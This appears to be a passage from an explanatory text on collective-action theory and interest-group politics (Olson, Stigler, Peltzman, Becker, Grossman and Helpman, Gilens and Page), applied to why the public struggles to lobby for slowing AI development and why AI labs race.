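Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." John Chamberlin showed in 1974 that this conflates two claims, that a larger group falls further short of its optimum and that it provides less of the collective good in absolute terms.

Olson's condition illustrates the difference. Suppose six more owners, each the same size as the small ones, join the seven. The group's gain from each unit of rebate rises from $100,000 to $160,000, and the largest owner's share falls from 40% to 25%. But 25% of $160,000 is still $40,000, so that owner still buys 20 units. Because the optimum rises from 50 units to 80, the shortfall grows from 30 units to 60, but nobody has less than before.

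If members adjust their gifts to what others give, the total can even rise as the group grows. Suppose each person has $100 and gives to a common fund until the money they have left equals the total in the fund.

| Members | Each gives | Total fund | Best fund for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $33 | $67 | $100 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | $450 |
| 99 | $1 | $99 | $4,950 |

(The last column assumes that a 1% rise in the fund gives people the same proportional benefit as a 1% rise in their own spending.) Each person gives less as the group grows, but the total still rises. Chamberlin's and Olson's claims both hold in this table.

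The result holds when one person's enjoyment of the good doesn't reduce another's. If the group is competing for a fixed sum, such as a $10 billion subsidy, each new member shrinks everyone's share, which weakens the incentive to contribute. Even then a larger group can win. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups competing for a prize when each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. If the burden rises at least as fast as the square of effort, a larger group does at least as well as a smaller one, even when members must divide the prize, because they also divide the work. If the burden equals the square of the hours worked, ten volunteers who give ten hours each bear a total burden of 1,000, while a hundred who give one hour each bear a total of 100.

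This fits phone calls and town meetings, where a person's first hour is easy and their fiftieth is miserable. It fits money less well, because a large company can give its ten-millionth dollar about as easily as its first.

One person's protection from an AI catastrophe takes nothing from anyone else's, so a larger group does not reduce each member's stake. In the lobbying example, a citizen would keep the dollar whether there were 260 million others or only a thousand, because the citizen's stake is $100,000 and giving a dollar is worthwhile only if the stake is at least $10 billion. The number of citizens still matters, because a larger group loses more when it fails to act, is harder to organise, and makes it harder to notice who doesn't pay.

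### Cooperation that the theory does not predict

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Laboratory experiments contradict a literal reading of it. In a typical one, four people get $10 each and may put any of it into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar returns 50 cents to the person who gives it, so a selfish player gives nothing. In the studies Ostrom reviewed, people gave 40% to 60% of their money in a single round. They gave less as the rounds were repeated, and in the last round, which was announced as such, more than 70% of players gave nothing.

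Isaac, Walker and Williams ran similar games in 1994 with up to 100 players. When they held the private return on a dollar constant, the large groups gave at least as much as the small ones, which supports Chamberlin. But the returns in all these games were far higher than in the lobbying case, where a dollar returns a thousandth of a cent. A return of 50 cents is 50,000 times that.

Ostrom also studied villages that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations, some with thousands of users. The users set rules, watched one another and fined people who cheated, lightly at first. They designed these selective incentives themselves, whereas Olson tended to look for a state or a union to impose them. Such incentives depend on people being able to see who cheats, as when an irrigator notices a neighbour opening a sluice out of turn. This is difficult to apply to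 political action, because nobody can see a neighbour failing to write to Congress.

People who deal with each other repeatedly also find it easier to cooperate, because each can do so on condition that the others do. The philosopher David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand can't, since each will look for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, contrasts Hume with Thomas Hobbes, who in effect analysed a dilemma that people face only once. Hume allowed for the future and for people's habit of discounting it.

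Russell Hardin developed this idea in his 1982 book *Collective Action*. He asked how small a subset of a large group could cooperate and still come out ahead if everybody else contributed nothing. In the lobbying example, the subset would need 100,000 citizens, because their combined stake is $10 billion, the level at which a dollar contributed pays for itself. That is only one adult in 2,600, and many American associations are much larger. But 100,000 strangers can't easily make their gifts conditional on one another, and few associations of that size run on conditional promises alone.

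### Patrons and entrepreneurs

Many groups do campaign for the general public, and Jack Walker studied how they got started. He surveyed more than 500 national associations at the beginning of the 1980s. Nearly nine in ten citizen groups had needed money from outside the membership to get started, compared with about a third of the groups that represented businesses. The money came from foundations, wealthy individuals, other associations and government agencies. Walker concluded that these patrons explained the growth of the groups better than selective incentives did.

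Patronage differs from Olson's "exploitation" of large members. The large landowner pays because they get 40% of the rebate. A rich person who funds a campaign against a catastrophe may have no larger personal stake than anyone else, and so presumably gives from conviction. One committed patron can replace millions of small donors who would never have paid. But the public's side is represented only where some patron shares its view, and the patron may disagree with the median voter about what a sensible slowdown is. AI campaign groups also rely heavily on large donors.

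Wilson's policy entrepreneurs also make up for a large group's failure to organise, but with effort instead of money. They do it for office, fame or principle. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the mid-1960s, and Congress passed a safety law over the industry's objections within a year of his book's publication.

Olson was sceptical about what such leaders could do. In an appendix added in 1971, he agreed that an entrepreneur can help a small group by brokering a bargain, but argued that no entrepreneur can bargain a latent group into paying, because each member's contribution still makes no difference. The economist Richard Wagner had pointed out that members of an unorganised group can still vote, so a politician can win their support by offering a law, without asking them to pay. Olson accepted this but replied that unorganised groups still do worse, pointing to the special-interest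 laws that democracies pass. An unorganised group can gain through elections only if its members care enough about the issue to reward the politician who takes it up.

### Do AI executives bear enough of the risk?

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson considered how much damage an organised group will do to everyone else for its own benefit. Suppose a group's members earn 1% of the national income and so bear about 1% of any loss to the economy. They gain from a policy that gives them $1 million unless it costs the country more than $100 million. If they earned a third of the national income, they would oppose the policy once it cost more than $3 million. Olson called a group with such a large share an encompassing organisation. His examples included Sweden's labour federation, which covered so much of the workforce that it couldn't ignore the effects of its demands on the economy.

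People who run AI companies would die in an AI catastrophe too, which might seem to give them an encompassing interest. Suppose a faster pace would add $1 billion to an executive's $10 billion fortune and raise everyone's chance of death by one percentage point. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Going from $50,000 to $10 billion takes 17.6 doublings. If dying is no worse for the executive than falling to $50,000, which surely understates the loss, the added risk lowers expected welfare by 0.18 doublings. The additional $1 billion raises it by only 0.14, so a selfish executive should refuse the faster pace.

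Sharing the risk therefore restrains the executive somewhat. But the executive would still accept any added risk below about 0.8 percentage points, and a risk of that size would cost the American public roughly $20 trillion, valued as before. An encompassing organisation would not impose $20 trillion of losses to gain $1 billion. The executive would, because they bear only one of some two million deaths but receive a large share of the profit.

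The executive may also think the danger is much smaller. At the 0.076 points derived earlier from the superforecasters' median, the gain is worth about ten times the personal risk. Large pension funds are somewhat more encompassing than founders, because they own shares in most of the economy and their members live in it, but few have a say in how fast a laboratory trains its next model.

Another reason personal danger may not slow an executive down is that holding back one company doesn't remove the danger if its competitors keep going.

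### The race is a separate problem

Citizens who want a slowdown fail to lobby for it because each would rather leave the expense to others. Firms and governments face a different collective-action problem: each may want everyone to slow down, yet lose by slowing down alone. Suppose two laboratories share a market worth 20. If they move at the same speed, they split it equally, but if only one races, it takes 15. Each laboratory that races also causes an expected harm of 4 to itself and 4 to the other.

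| Laboratory A's payoff | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 10 | 1 |
| A races | 11 | 2 |

Whatever B does, racing adds 5 to A's sales and 4 to the harm A suffers. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 2 each instead of 10. If each laboratory's own share of the harm rose above 5, neither would race. The table does not include harm to anyone else.

Olson's distinction between two kinds of collective good helps to explain why the same firms can lobby together and still be unable to slow down together. A favourable law is what he calls an inclusive good, because a firm that doesn't help to pay for it takes nothing from the firms that do. The high price a cartel maintains by restricting output is an exclusive good, because a single firm outside the cartel can expand and take its customers. An agreed slowdown resembles the cartel because it needs nearly every serious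 competitor to take part, which gives each one great power to hold out. American antitrust law also makes such agreements between competitors risky.

Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, applied this reasoning to the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. He argued that companies that ignored a voluntary pause would get ahead while still benefiting from everyone else's caution, so only enforceable rules could work. The same problem also arises between countries. If the United States regulated its developers, China and Japan could continue developing AI. Juvshik compared this to climate change, where the United Nations cannot enforce the Paris Agreement.

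The comparison with emissions may understate how hard it is to get AI developers to cooperate. Each country's cut in emissions does some good whatever the others do, but caution by all but one AI developer may achieve little if a single reckless one is enough to cause a catastrophe. In another respect AI is the easier case, because only a few firms and countries can train the most advanced models. They form an intermediate group, whose members can watch one another and retaliate, so they may or may not cooperate, whereas 260 million citizens could not be expected to organise.

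The two problems need different remedies. Patrons, entrepreneurs and selective incentives can give the public a lobby, but a lobby can't stop a race unless it wins a rule that binds the racers. Such a rule would also help the firms with their own problem, so a developer may sincerely ask for one. It may still fight a rule that binds only American companies, or only the largest, because that rule moves it from 2 to 1 in the table. So a company's opposition to a particular slowdown bill is poor evidence that it wants the whole industry to go faster.

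## How organised interests influence policy and when they lose

Olson's theory explains which groups organise, but not what they can get from a government or why politicians who need votes would grant them policies that most voters dislike. From the 1970s, economists modelled this as an exchange in which groups give politicians money and votes in return for policy. Their models differ on how far the exchange moves policy away from what unorganised people want. Political scientists have also found forms of influence that involve no exchange.

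### Stigler: industries buy regulation from parties

*The theory of economic regulation*, by Stigler, starts from the premise that the state can force people to do things and companies cannot. An industry might want the state to use that power in four ways: to tax the public and give the industry the money, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitutes such as margarine for butter, and to enforce fixed prices.

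Industries often prefer limits on competition to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who then share them. Stigler used this to explain the American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one.

Political parties supply these favours because they need votes, as well as money and labour to run their organisations. A representative who refuses ten large industries can expect all ten to back an opponent. The people who pay for the favours struggle to oppose them through elections, because each person has a single vote that covers every issue. They can't vote against the oil quota without also voting against whatever they like about the candidate.

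Stigler didn't think industries get everything they ask for. Small firms have votes too, so they receive more than their share. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. An organised opponent can also get an industry restricted. In the early 1930s the railways wanted to hold back trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

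Stigler compared truck weight limits across the 48 states. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks threatened railways mainly on short routes. This is decent evidence that rules depend on how much organised groups on both sides stand to gain or lose. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licences earlier, but more than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

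Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now equate his theory with that idea. According to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), regulation sometimes but not always does more harm than the problem it addresses, and Stigler's lasting contribution was to get economists to study the politics of regulation.

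Stigler's most specific prediction is that any industry with enough political power will try to keep out new rivals. Altman's 2023 proposal to license AI developers fits it, since a licence is a barrier to entry. But an executive who sincerely feared the technology might make the same proposal, so the proposal alone can't confirm the theory.

### Peltzman: why no side takes everything

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman asked why regulators don't give an industry the monopoly price. In his model, a politician sets a price to win as much support as possible. A higher price wins support from producers and loses it among consumers. At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak, so a small price cut costs producers almost nothing, while consumers still notice it. The politician therefore gains support by setting the price a little below the monopoly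 price.

The same reasoning applies to the pace of AI development. Suppose that at pace s, on the same scale from 0 to 10, the industry's profit is 20s − s² and the public's loss is s².

| Pace | Industry's profit | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 7.5 | 94 | 56 |
| 9 | 99 | 81 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

The step from 9 to 10 adds 1 to the industry's profit and 19 to the public's loss. Suppose a politician gains k units of support for each unit of profit and loses one for each unit of public loss. Support is greatest at a pace of 10k/(k + 1). If k is 1, the politician chooses 5. If the industry is well organised and the public is not, k might be 3, and the politician chooses 7.5. If k is 9, the politician chooses 9, and no value of k raises the pace to 10.

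Policy can also change while the lobby stays equally strong. If an accident doubled the public's loss at every pace, a politician with k = 3 would lower the pace from 7.5 to 6. Peltzman similarly expected regulators to favour producers in recessions and consumers in booms.

The compromise depends on the shape of the curves. If profit kept rising steeply all the way to 10, a politician who valued profit enough would choose 10. The model also shows only that an industry won't get its ideal policy. A pace of 9 would be a compromise in Peltzman's sense even if the public wanted 3.

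### Becker: waste strengthens the opposition

*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker 1983) treats politics as a contest between groups that press the government from opposite sides. Its central quantity is deadweight cost, the part of a loss that nobody else receives as a gain. Suppose a subsidy costs taxpayers $130, because the tax discourages some useful work, and is worth $80 to its recipients. The recipients would spend up to $80 to get it, and the taxpayers up to $130 to stop it. A more wasteful subsidy might cost taxpayers $200 and be worth $50 to its recipients. Because waste lowers what supporters would spend on a policy and raises what opponents would spend against it, Becker expected pressure groups to limit the most inefficient policies.

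He didn't expect efficient policies to always win, because groups differ in how well they turn effort into pressure. Free riding matters only relative to rival groups, so a group that controls it badly can still beat one that controls it worse.

Spreading a tax over more people also reduces the total waste it causes, because waste grows roughly with the square of the tax rate. If taking $100 from one person wastes $10, taking $10 from each of ten people wastes only $1 in total. Becker concluded that successful groups tend to be small relative to the groups that pay for their gains. Spreading the risk of a catastrophe over more people doesn't reduce it in this way.

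Whether Becker's brake works on AI policy depends on whether the losers already exert pressure. In the lobbying example, a citizen's dollar returned a thousandth of a cent. If faster development were ten times as dangerous, it would return a hundredth of a cent, and the citizen would still keep the dollar. Greater waste produces greater resistance from a trade association or union that is already lobbying, but it may produce none from 260 million people who are not.

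Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, object that Becker left the cost of lobbying out of his measure of waste. If two groups each spend $50 fighting over a $100 transfer, they use up its whole value, even if the transfer itself wastes nothing. Hillman and Ursprung contrast Becker with Gordon Tullock, an economist who thought politicians sometimes choose a wasteful way to help a group because it hides the favour, which means waste can help the lobby. Voters would notice a large pay rise for bus drivers, so a politician might instead subsidise near-empty routes, which creates jobs for drivers at a higher cost to the public.

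There is little evidence on Becker's model of competing interest groups. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied pressure over additions to the American endangered species list. Groups responded to the costs and benefits of a listing, as Becker would expect, but she found no evidence that pressure from one side changed how hard the other pressed.

### Grossman and Helpman: how much more an organised person counts

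*Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1994, expresses the exchange between lobbies and politicians as a precise formula. The paper is about tariffs, but its logic applies to any policy.

1. Each lobby offers the government a payment for every policy it might choose, with larger payments for policies the lobby likes better.
2. The government chooses the policy with the highest total of contributions plus a times the welfare of the whole population. Here a is the number of dollars in contributions that the government would give up to spare the population a loss of one dollar.
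3. A lobby raises its offer by one dollar when a policy is worth one dollar more to its members.
4. A dollar gained by an organised person therefore counts as 1 + a, once through the contribution and a times through general welfare. A dollar gained by an unorganised person counts as a.

Organised people count (1 + a)/a times as much as unorganised people. They count 11 times as much at a = 0.1, twice as much at a = 1, and only 2% more at a = 50.

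Suppose a faster pace would bring a group of firms $100 million and cost an unorganised public $150 million, so the country loses $50 million overall. To accept the policy, the government wants contributions equal to a times that loss. If a is 1, the firms pay $50 million and keep the other $50 million. If a is 2, the government wants $100 million and the firms only break even. If a is 3, it wants $150 million, which is more than the firms would gain, so they don't pay. The firms can afford the policy only when the public's loss is less than (1 + a)/a times their gain, the same ratio as before.

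Now suppose the public has a lobby too. It would pay up to $150 million to stop the policy, and the firms would pay up to $100 million to get it. The slower pace wins whatever the value of a, because when everybody is organised, all gains and losses get the same weight, 1 + a, which doesn't change which policy has the highest total. The bias in this model comes entirely from some people having a lobby and others not. A greedier government makes the bias larger only when some people lack a lobby.

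The public may still have to pay. At a = 1 the government counts the $50 million loss at its full value, so the firms' $100 million offer outweighs it by $50 million. The public must contribute that much to keep a policy it would have had for free if nobody lobbied.

Grossman and Helpman took the set of lobbies as given. In *Endogenous Lobby Formation and Endogenous Protection*, Devashish Mitra let people decide whether to form one. In his model, the industries that organised had more capital, fewer owners and less geographical spread, much as Olson would expect. Under some conditions the result was free trade even when the government valued contributions very highly. So how much a government values contributions doesn't reliably predict how distorted its policy will be.

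### Estimates from American trade policy

The value of a is an empirical question, and economists have estimated it mainly from trade barriers. The model gives a formula for each industry's tariff. As a share of the domestic price, the tariff equals

(I − α)/(a + α) × z/e

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 otherwise, and α is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby. The ratio of domestic output to imports is z, and e measures how strongly imports fall when their price rises. An industry gains more from a tariff if it sells a lot at home, and the country loses less if imports are small and respond little to price.

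Under the formula, low barriers imply a high a. Suppose half the population belongs to a lobby, an organised industry produces twice as much as the country imports, and e is 1. The tariff would make up 67% of the domestic price if a were 1, but only 2% if a were 49.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, applied the formula to American manufacturing in 1983. They used quotas, anti-dumping duties and other barriers, but not ordinary tariffs, because governments negotiate those with one another. They estimated that the government put a weight of 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which makes *a* about 49. The 95% confidence interval for the weight on welfare is 0.97 to 0.99, so *a* could range from 32 to 99. Organised people would then count only 1% to 3% more than unorganised people. Goldberg and Maggi could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared about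 welfare alone. Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay, in *Is Protection for Sale?* (2000), estimated values of *a* above 1,000.

Taken at face value, these estimates mean that lobbying hardly matters. There are good reasons not to take them at face value.

Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of the weight the government puts on welfare depends on how they measured protection. They used the share of an industry's imports that faced any barrier, which averaged 13%. This greatly understated protection in some industries. The share for cars was 7%, although limits on Japanese imports had raised prices as much as a tariff of about 60% would have. When Goldberg and Maggi doubled and tripled the measure, the estimated weight on welfare fell.

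It is also hard to tell which industries were organised. Every industry in the data gave money to politicians, so Goldberg and Maggi had to choose a level of giving above which they counted an industry as having a trade lobby. *Empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model* (Ederington and Minier, 2008) points out that the formula gives industries without a lobby a negative tariff, which means subsidising competing imports. Yet industries that researchers label unorganised do receive protection, perhaps because they have been mislabelled. Treating every industry as organised produces more realistic values of a, but removes the contrast between organised and unorganised groups that the model is meant to explain.

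The size of the contributions doesn't fit either. At a = 49, the government would want at least $49 in contributions for each dollar a barrier cost the country. Economists estimated that American import barriers in the mid-1980s cost billions of dollars a year, so lobbies should have paid hundreds of billions. Political action committees of every kind gave less than $100 million to congressional candidates in the 1982 elections. The low barriers suggest a government that hardly sells policy at all, but the small contributions suggest one that sells it for little money, and no single value of a explains both.

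Other critics doubt that the standard test can distinguish Grossman and Helpman's model from its rivals. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated data from a simpler model in which the government protects organised industries when their imports surge. When they ran the standard test on this data, the results appeared to support Grossman and Helpman. Wilfred Ethier makes a related criticism in *Selling 'Protection for Sale'*.

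Even a reliable estimate for trade in 1983 might be of little use for understanding AI. Retailers, exporters and foreign governments oppose import barriers, so some of those who lose from trade protection are organised. The estimates also concern influence that groups buy with contributions, and much lobbying doesn't work that way.

### Influence without a bargain

Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, criticises Grossman and Helpman for giving lobbies full control of the agenda and leaving out the legislature. Real lobbyists deal with hundreds of legislators who have little time, limited knowledge and many other bills to consider.

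Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would waste money if they were trying to buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists instead give these allies free research, draft text and information about who might support a bill. Legislators don't have enough staff to pursue everything they want, so they tend to work harder on the issues where they get this help.

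Suppose a legislator's office has 40 hours a week for technology policy and wants to split its effort evenly between pre-emption and child safety. A company that favours pre-emption then provides 20 hours of work on it. To keep the split even, the office adds 10 of its own hours to the company's 20 and spends its other 30 on child safety. Effort on pre-emption rises from 20 hours to 30, an increase of only half what the company provided. Nobody has changed their mind or their vote, so a researcher looking for changed votes would find nothing.

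If lobbying is a subsidy, a group needs allies in office before its money can do much, and even allies who agree with the group entirely will neglect its issue if it has few staff.

Organised interests also influence policy through the information they supply. Legislators and officials often need facts that only an industry has, such as what a safety test costs or what a new model can do. A lobbyist who lies may lose their trust, but a one-sided selection of true facts, which Downs expected to sway voters, can mislead legislators too. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between informed parties with opposed interests can bring out the truth even if the decision-maker is naive. The danger of being misled is greatest when only one side can afford to do the research. In the theoretical paper *Investing in Influence*, this kind of persuasive lobbying systematically pulls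 policy away from what the majority wants.

Groups may also win by keeping an issue from coming up. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued this in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), against political scientists who measured power by who won open disputes. They wrote that a powerful group can also limit politics to questions that don't threaten it. Someone who studied only the open disputes would then miss the group's power, because they would see a fair contest over unimportant matters.

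It is hard to test whether organised interests have kept an issue out of politics, because few people may care about it anyway. Matthew Crenson tried by comparing two neighbouring Indiana steel towns with dirty air. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. The company had done little to oppose a law openly, and Crenson argued that its reputation for power was enough to delay one. The comparison can't rule out that people in Gary sincerely put their jobs ahead of cleaner air.

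Money may buy access to legislators even where it doesn't buy votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) tested its effect on access in an experiment with a liberal campaign group, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group described the members as local campaign donors in 64 randomly chosen requests and as local constituents in the other 127.

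| Who attended or joined the meeting | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior policy staff, or the member | 5.5% | 18.8% |

Because offices were randomly assigned to hear the word "donors", other differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap. This is a great strength of the design, since observational studies rarely show whether politicians help donors or donors give to politicians who already agree with them. But the first row compares only 8 offices with 3, so the true ratio could be well below or above five. More than four in five offices that heard about donors still sent nobody senior. The experiment also did not measure whether the meetings changed what legislators later did.

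### Quiet issues and issues that unite business

All these channels work better when few people are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, whether they wanted more protection or less. Few voters cared, so politicians deferred to the managers' expertise and left the details to committees that included business representatives. Managers did worse on executive pay, which newspapers covered heavily and which easily angered voters.

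The comparison is useful because the same sort of people had the same money and contacts in both cases. The difference was salience, or how much voters care about an issue. But Culpepper studied only a handful of countries and had no control over which issues became salient. Managers' demands may provoke public anger, and an industry may work to keep an issue out of public view, so we can't infer from his cases how much policy would change if a quiet issue drew attention.

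On this account, a single AI bill could involve both kinds of politics. Voters may follow whether the bill would slow AI down, but hardly any will follow how it defines a covered developer or the deadline it sets for reporting an accident. A firm that loses the public argument can still regain much of what it lost by influencing the definitions.

Mark Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that business is not most powerful when it is united. He identified more than 2,000 issues between 1953 and 1996 on which business broadly agreed, using the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, which has members in every industry and tends to avoid questions that divide them. Most were prominent issues that split the parties, such as taxes and labour law. Congress's decisions on them followed public opinion and election results, and business spending on lobbying and campaigns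 made little difference.

Unity among businesses is a sign of a broad conflict, which attracts voters, unions and opposing politicians. Smith's finding fits Olson's view that industries do best on matters special to themselves. It doesn't show that business lacks power in general, because Smith left out the narrow provisions that only one industry cares about. His method also tracks year-to-year changes in opinion and law, so if business slowly changed public opinion, the government would still appear to be following the public.

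### Does the side with more money win?

The largest study of ordinary lobbying battles is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports and asked each what they had most recently worked on, which gave them 98 issues. They identified everybody active on each side, added up their resources and followed the issues for four years, from the end of the Clinton administration into George W. Bush's first term.

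Policy had not changed on about six in ten issues by the end, but when it did change, the change was usually large. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won only about half the time, and lobbying spending predicted results barely better. The side with more allies among senior officials won more than three-quarters of the time.

Part of the reason is that wealth didn't line up neatly with one position. A large company often faced other large companies or sided with a poor charity. Because the study selected its cases at random, it is more representative than a collection of famous scandals, where an author may pick cases in which the richer side won.

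Spending can help groups win even if it correlates only weakly with victory, because groups spend more when they are more likely to lose. Suppose a firm spends little on easy fights, which it has a 90% chance of winning, and heavily on hard ones, where spending raises its chance from 50% to 80%. It will lose more often where it spends more, even though the spending helps.

The sampling also leaves out issues that nobody lobbied on, where Bachrach and Baratz would look for the greatest power. And the study measures changes from existing policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues themselves suggest already reflects the advantages of wealthy groups in earlier fights, so that those groups mostly need to defend it. If so, wealthy groups can have most of what they want even when the status quo holds on six issues out of ten.

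That explanation fits AI less well than tax or trade. Few companies had to fight for the right to train large models, so in disputes over training limits, AI developers have the advantage of defending the status quo without having lobbied to create it.

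## Whether policy follows the majority, the affluent or business

Studies of lobbying battles compare organised groups with one another, so they don't show whether government does what the public wants. Testing that requires a record of public opinion on many specific proposals and of what the government did about each. The political scientist Martin Gilens spent years building one. In a 2005 article he concluded that when Americans on different incomes disagree, policy is fairly responsive to the well-off and "virtually unrelated" to what people on low and middle incomes want. He developed the argument in his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, and in 2014 he and Benjamin Page added interest groups to the analysis.

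Scholars have cited this work more than 8,000 times, often as evidence that ordinary Americans have no say in policy. If that were true, a majority that wants slower AI could expect nothing from Congress unless richer people or business wanted it too. But Enns (2026) showed in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that one step in the analysis could have produced the result even if policy responded equally to rich and poor. Both sides define policy responsiveness as how much the chance that the government adopts a policy rises as a group's support for it rises.

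### What Gilens and Page measured

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) uses 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants started with 1,923 questions and dropped those on constitutional amendments or Supreme Court rulings, those without answers by income, and those where it was unclear whether policy had changed. They then searched news reports, government data and academic papers to see whether the government made each change within four years of the survey. When the government made a change, it usually did so within two years.

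Income brackets varied between surveys, so Gilens couldn't compare the same brackets across years. For each question, he converted incomes into percentiles and fitted a curve to estimate support for the policy at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The curve included the square of income, so it could show higher support among people in the middle than among the rich or poor. In 2012, the three percentiles corresponded to household incomes of about $12,200, $51,000 and $146,000. Gilens and Page used the 50th percentile to represent the average citizen and the 90th to represent economic elites.

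To measure what organised groups wanted, Gilens took the groups that *Fortune* magazine had listed as the most powerful in Washington and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, which made 43 in all. His team recorded whether each one strongly or somewhat favoured or opposed each change, and combined the positions into a single score:

ln(strongly for + ½ × somewhat for + 1) − ln(strongly against + ½ × somewhat against + 1)

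Because the score uses logarithms, each extra group on a side counts for less than the one before. If nobody is opposed, the first strong supporter raises the score by 0.69 and the eleventh raises it by only 0.09.

### Four theories and one set of estimates

Gilens and Page tested four theories of American politics against one another. In majoritarian electoral democracy, politicians compete for votes and so give average citizens what they want. In economic-elite domination, policy follows the wishes of wealthy people. In the two pluralist theories, policy results from contests between organised groups. Under majoritarian pluralism those groups together represent most people fairly well, while under biased pluralism business groups dominate, as Olson's account of who organises would suggest.

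The table shows how much influence each theory predicts for four sets of people. Mass-based groups include unions and membership organisations such as the AARP, which represents older Americans. The last row gives estimates from a model that includes all four sets, so each number is one set's effect with the other three held constant.

| Theory | Average citizens | Affluent | Mass-based groups | Business groups |
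|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian electoral democracy | Substantial | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Economic-elite domination | Some | Substantial | Little or none | Some |
| Majoritarian pluralism | Some | Little or none | Substantial | Substantial |
| Biased pluralism | Little or none | Little or none | Some | Substantial |
| **Estimated coefficient** | **0.05** | **0.78** | **0.24** | **0.43** |

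Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so a coefficient is the effect of moving from the lowest value in the data to the highest. The 0.05 for average citizens is too small to distinguish from zero, and no theory in the table fits the other three numbers exactly. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups both have substantial influence, while average citizens have little or none.

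Gilens and Page estimated that average citizens have almost no independent influence on policy once the preferences of the affluent and interest groups are taken into account. When they tested each set of preferences separately, the coefficients were 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for all interest groups together. When they tested all three at once, the coefficients were 0.03, 0.76 and 0.56. Their explanation is that average citizens often get what they want because the affluent want it too.

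The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The figure was 16% when five interest groups were strongly opposed and 47% when five were strongly in favour. It stayed near 30% however many average citizens favoured the change. Together, these measures explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

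Business groups mattered more than mass-based ones mainly because there were more of them. On average, about twice as many business groups took part in each issue, and each had about as much effect as a mass-based group. Business groups also rarely opposed one another, taking opposite sides on less than 5% of the issues where at least one of them took a position.

### How often majorities get the change they want

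In these data, the government adopted changes favoured by a narrow majority of the public only about 30% of the time, and changes favoured by 80% of the public only about 43% of the time. When the affluent and interest groups both strongly supported a change, the rate was about 56%. These rates are the clearest measure we have of status quo bias, and they don't depend on working out whose views caused the result.

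Organised groups add to the bias because they defend existing policy more often than they try to change it. At least one group took a position on 1,357 of the proposals. A majority of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of those cases and supported it in 36%.

The rates may overstate how often the public fails to get what it wants. If pollsters ask about three versions of a prescription-drug benefit and Congress passes one, the other two may count as failures even though people got the benefit. A law passed in the fifth year after the poll also counts as a failure. Still, these effects would have to be very large to raise 43% to a rate close to majority rule.

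Firms may already train whatever models they like, so a majority that wants a law to slow AI wants a change in policy. Judging by this record, its chance of success would be less than 50%, before accounting for any industry opposition.

### The first critics and Gilens's replies

Enns (2015) criticised these findings in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. He argued that policy typically matches the preferences of middle-income people about as well as those of the affluent, because the two groups want much the same things. That would explain why middle-income people don't revolt against a system that supposedly ignores them.

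In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) replied that he had made the point about overlapping preferences himself, and that influencing a policy is different from happening to like it. He also doubted that outcomes matched middle-class preferences often enough to leave people satisfied. The distinction between influence and coincidence matters most where interests differ, because people on middle incomes who had been getting their way only by coincidence would not get it when the affluent wanted something else.

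In 2015, Omar Bashir ran simulations based on Gilens and Page's analysis and found that their statistical test tended to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens by a wide margin. Gilens replied in 2016 that the error came from Bashir's simulations, not the original method, because the simulations' assumptions didn't match the real data.

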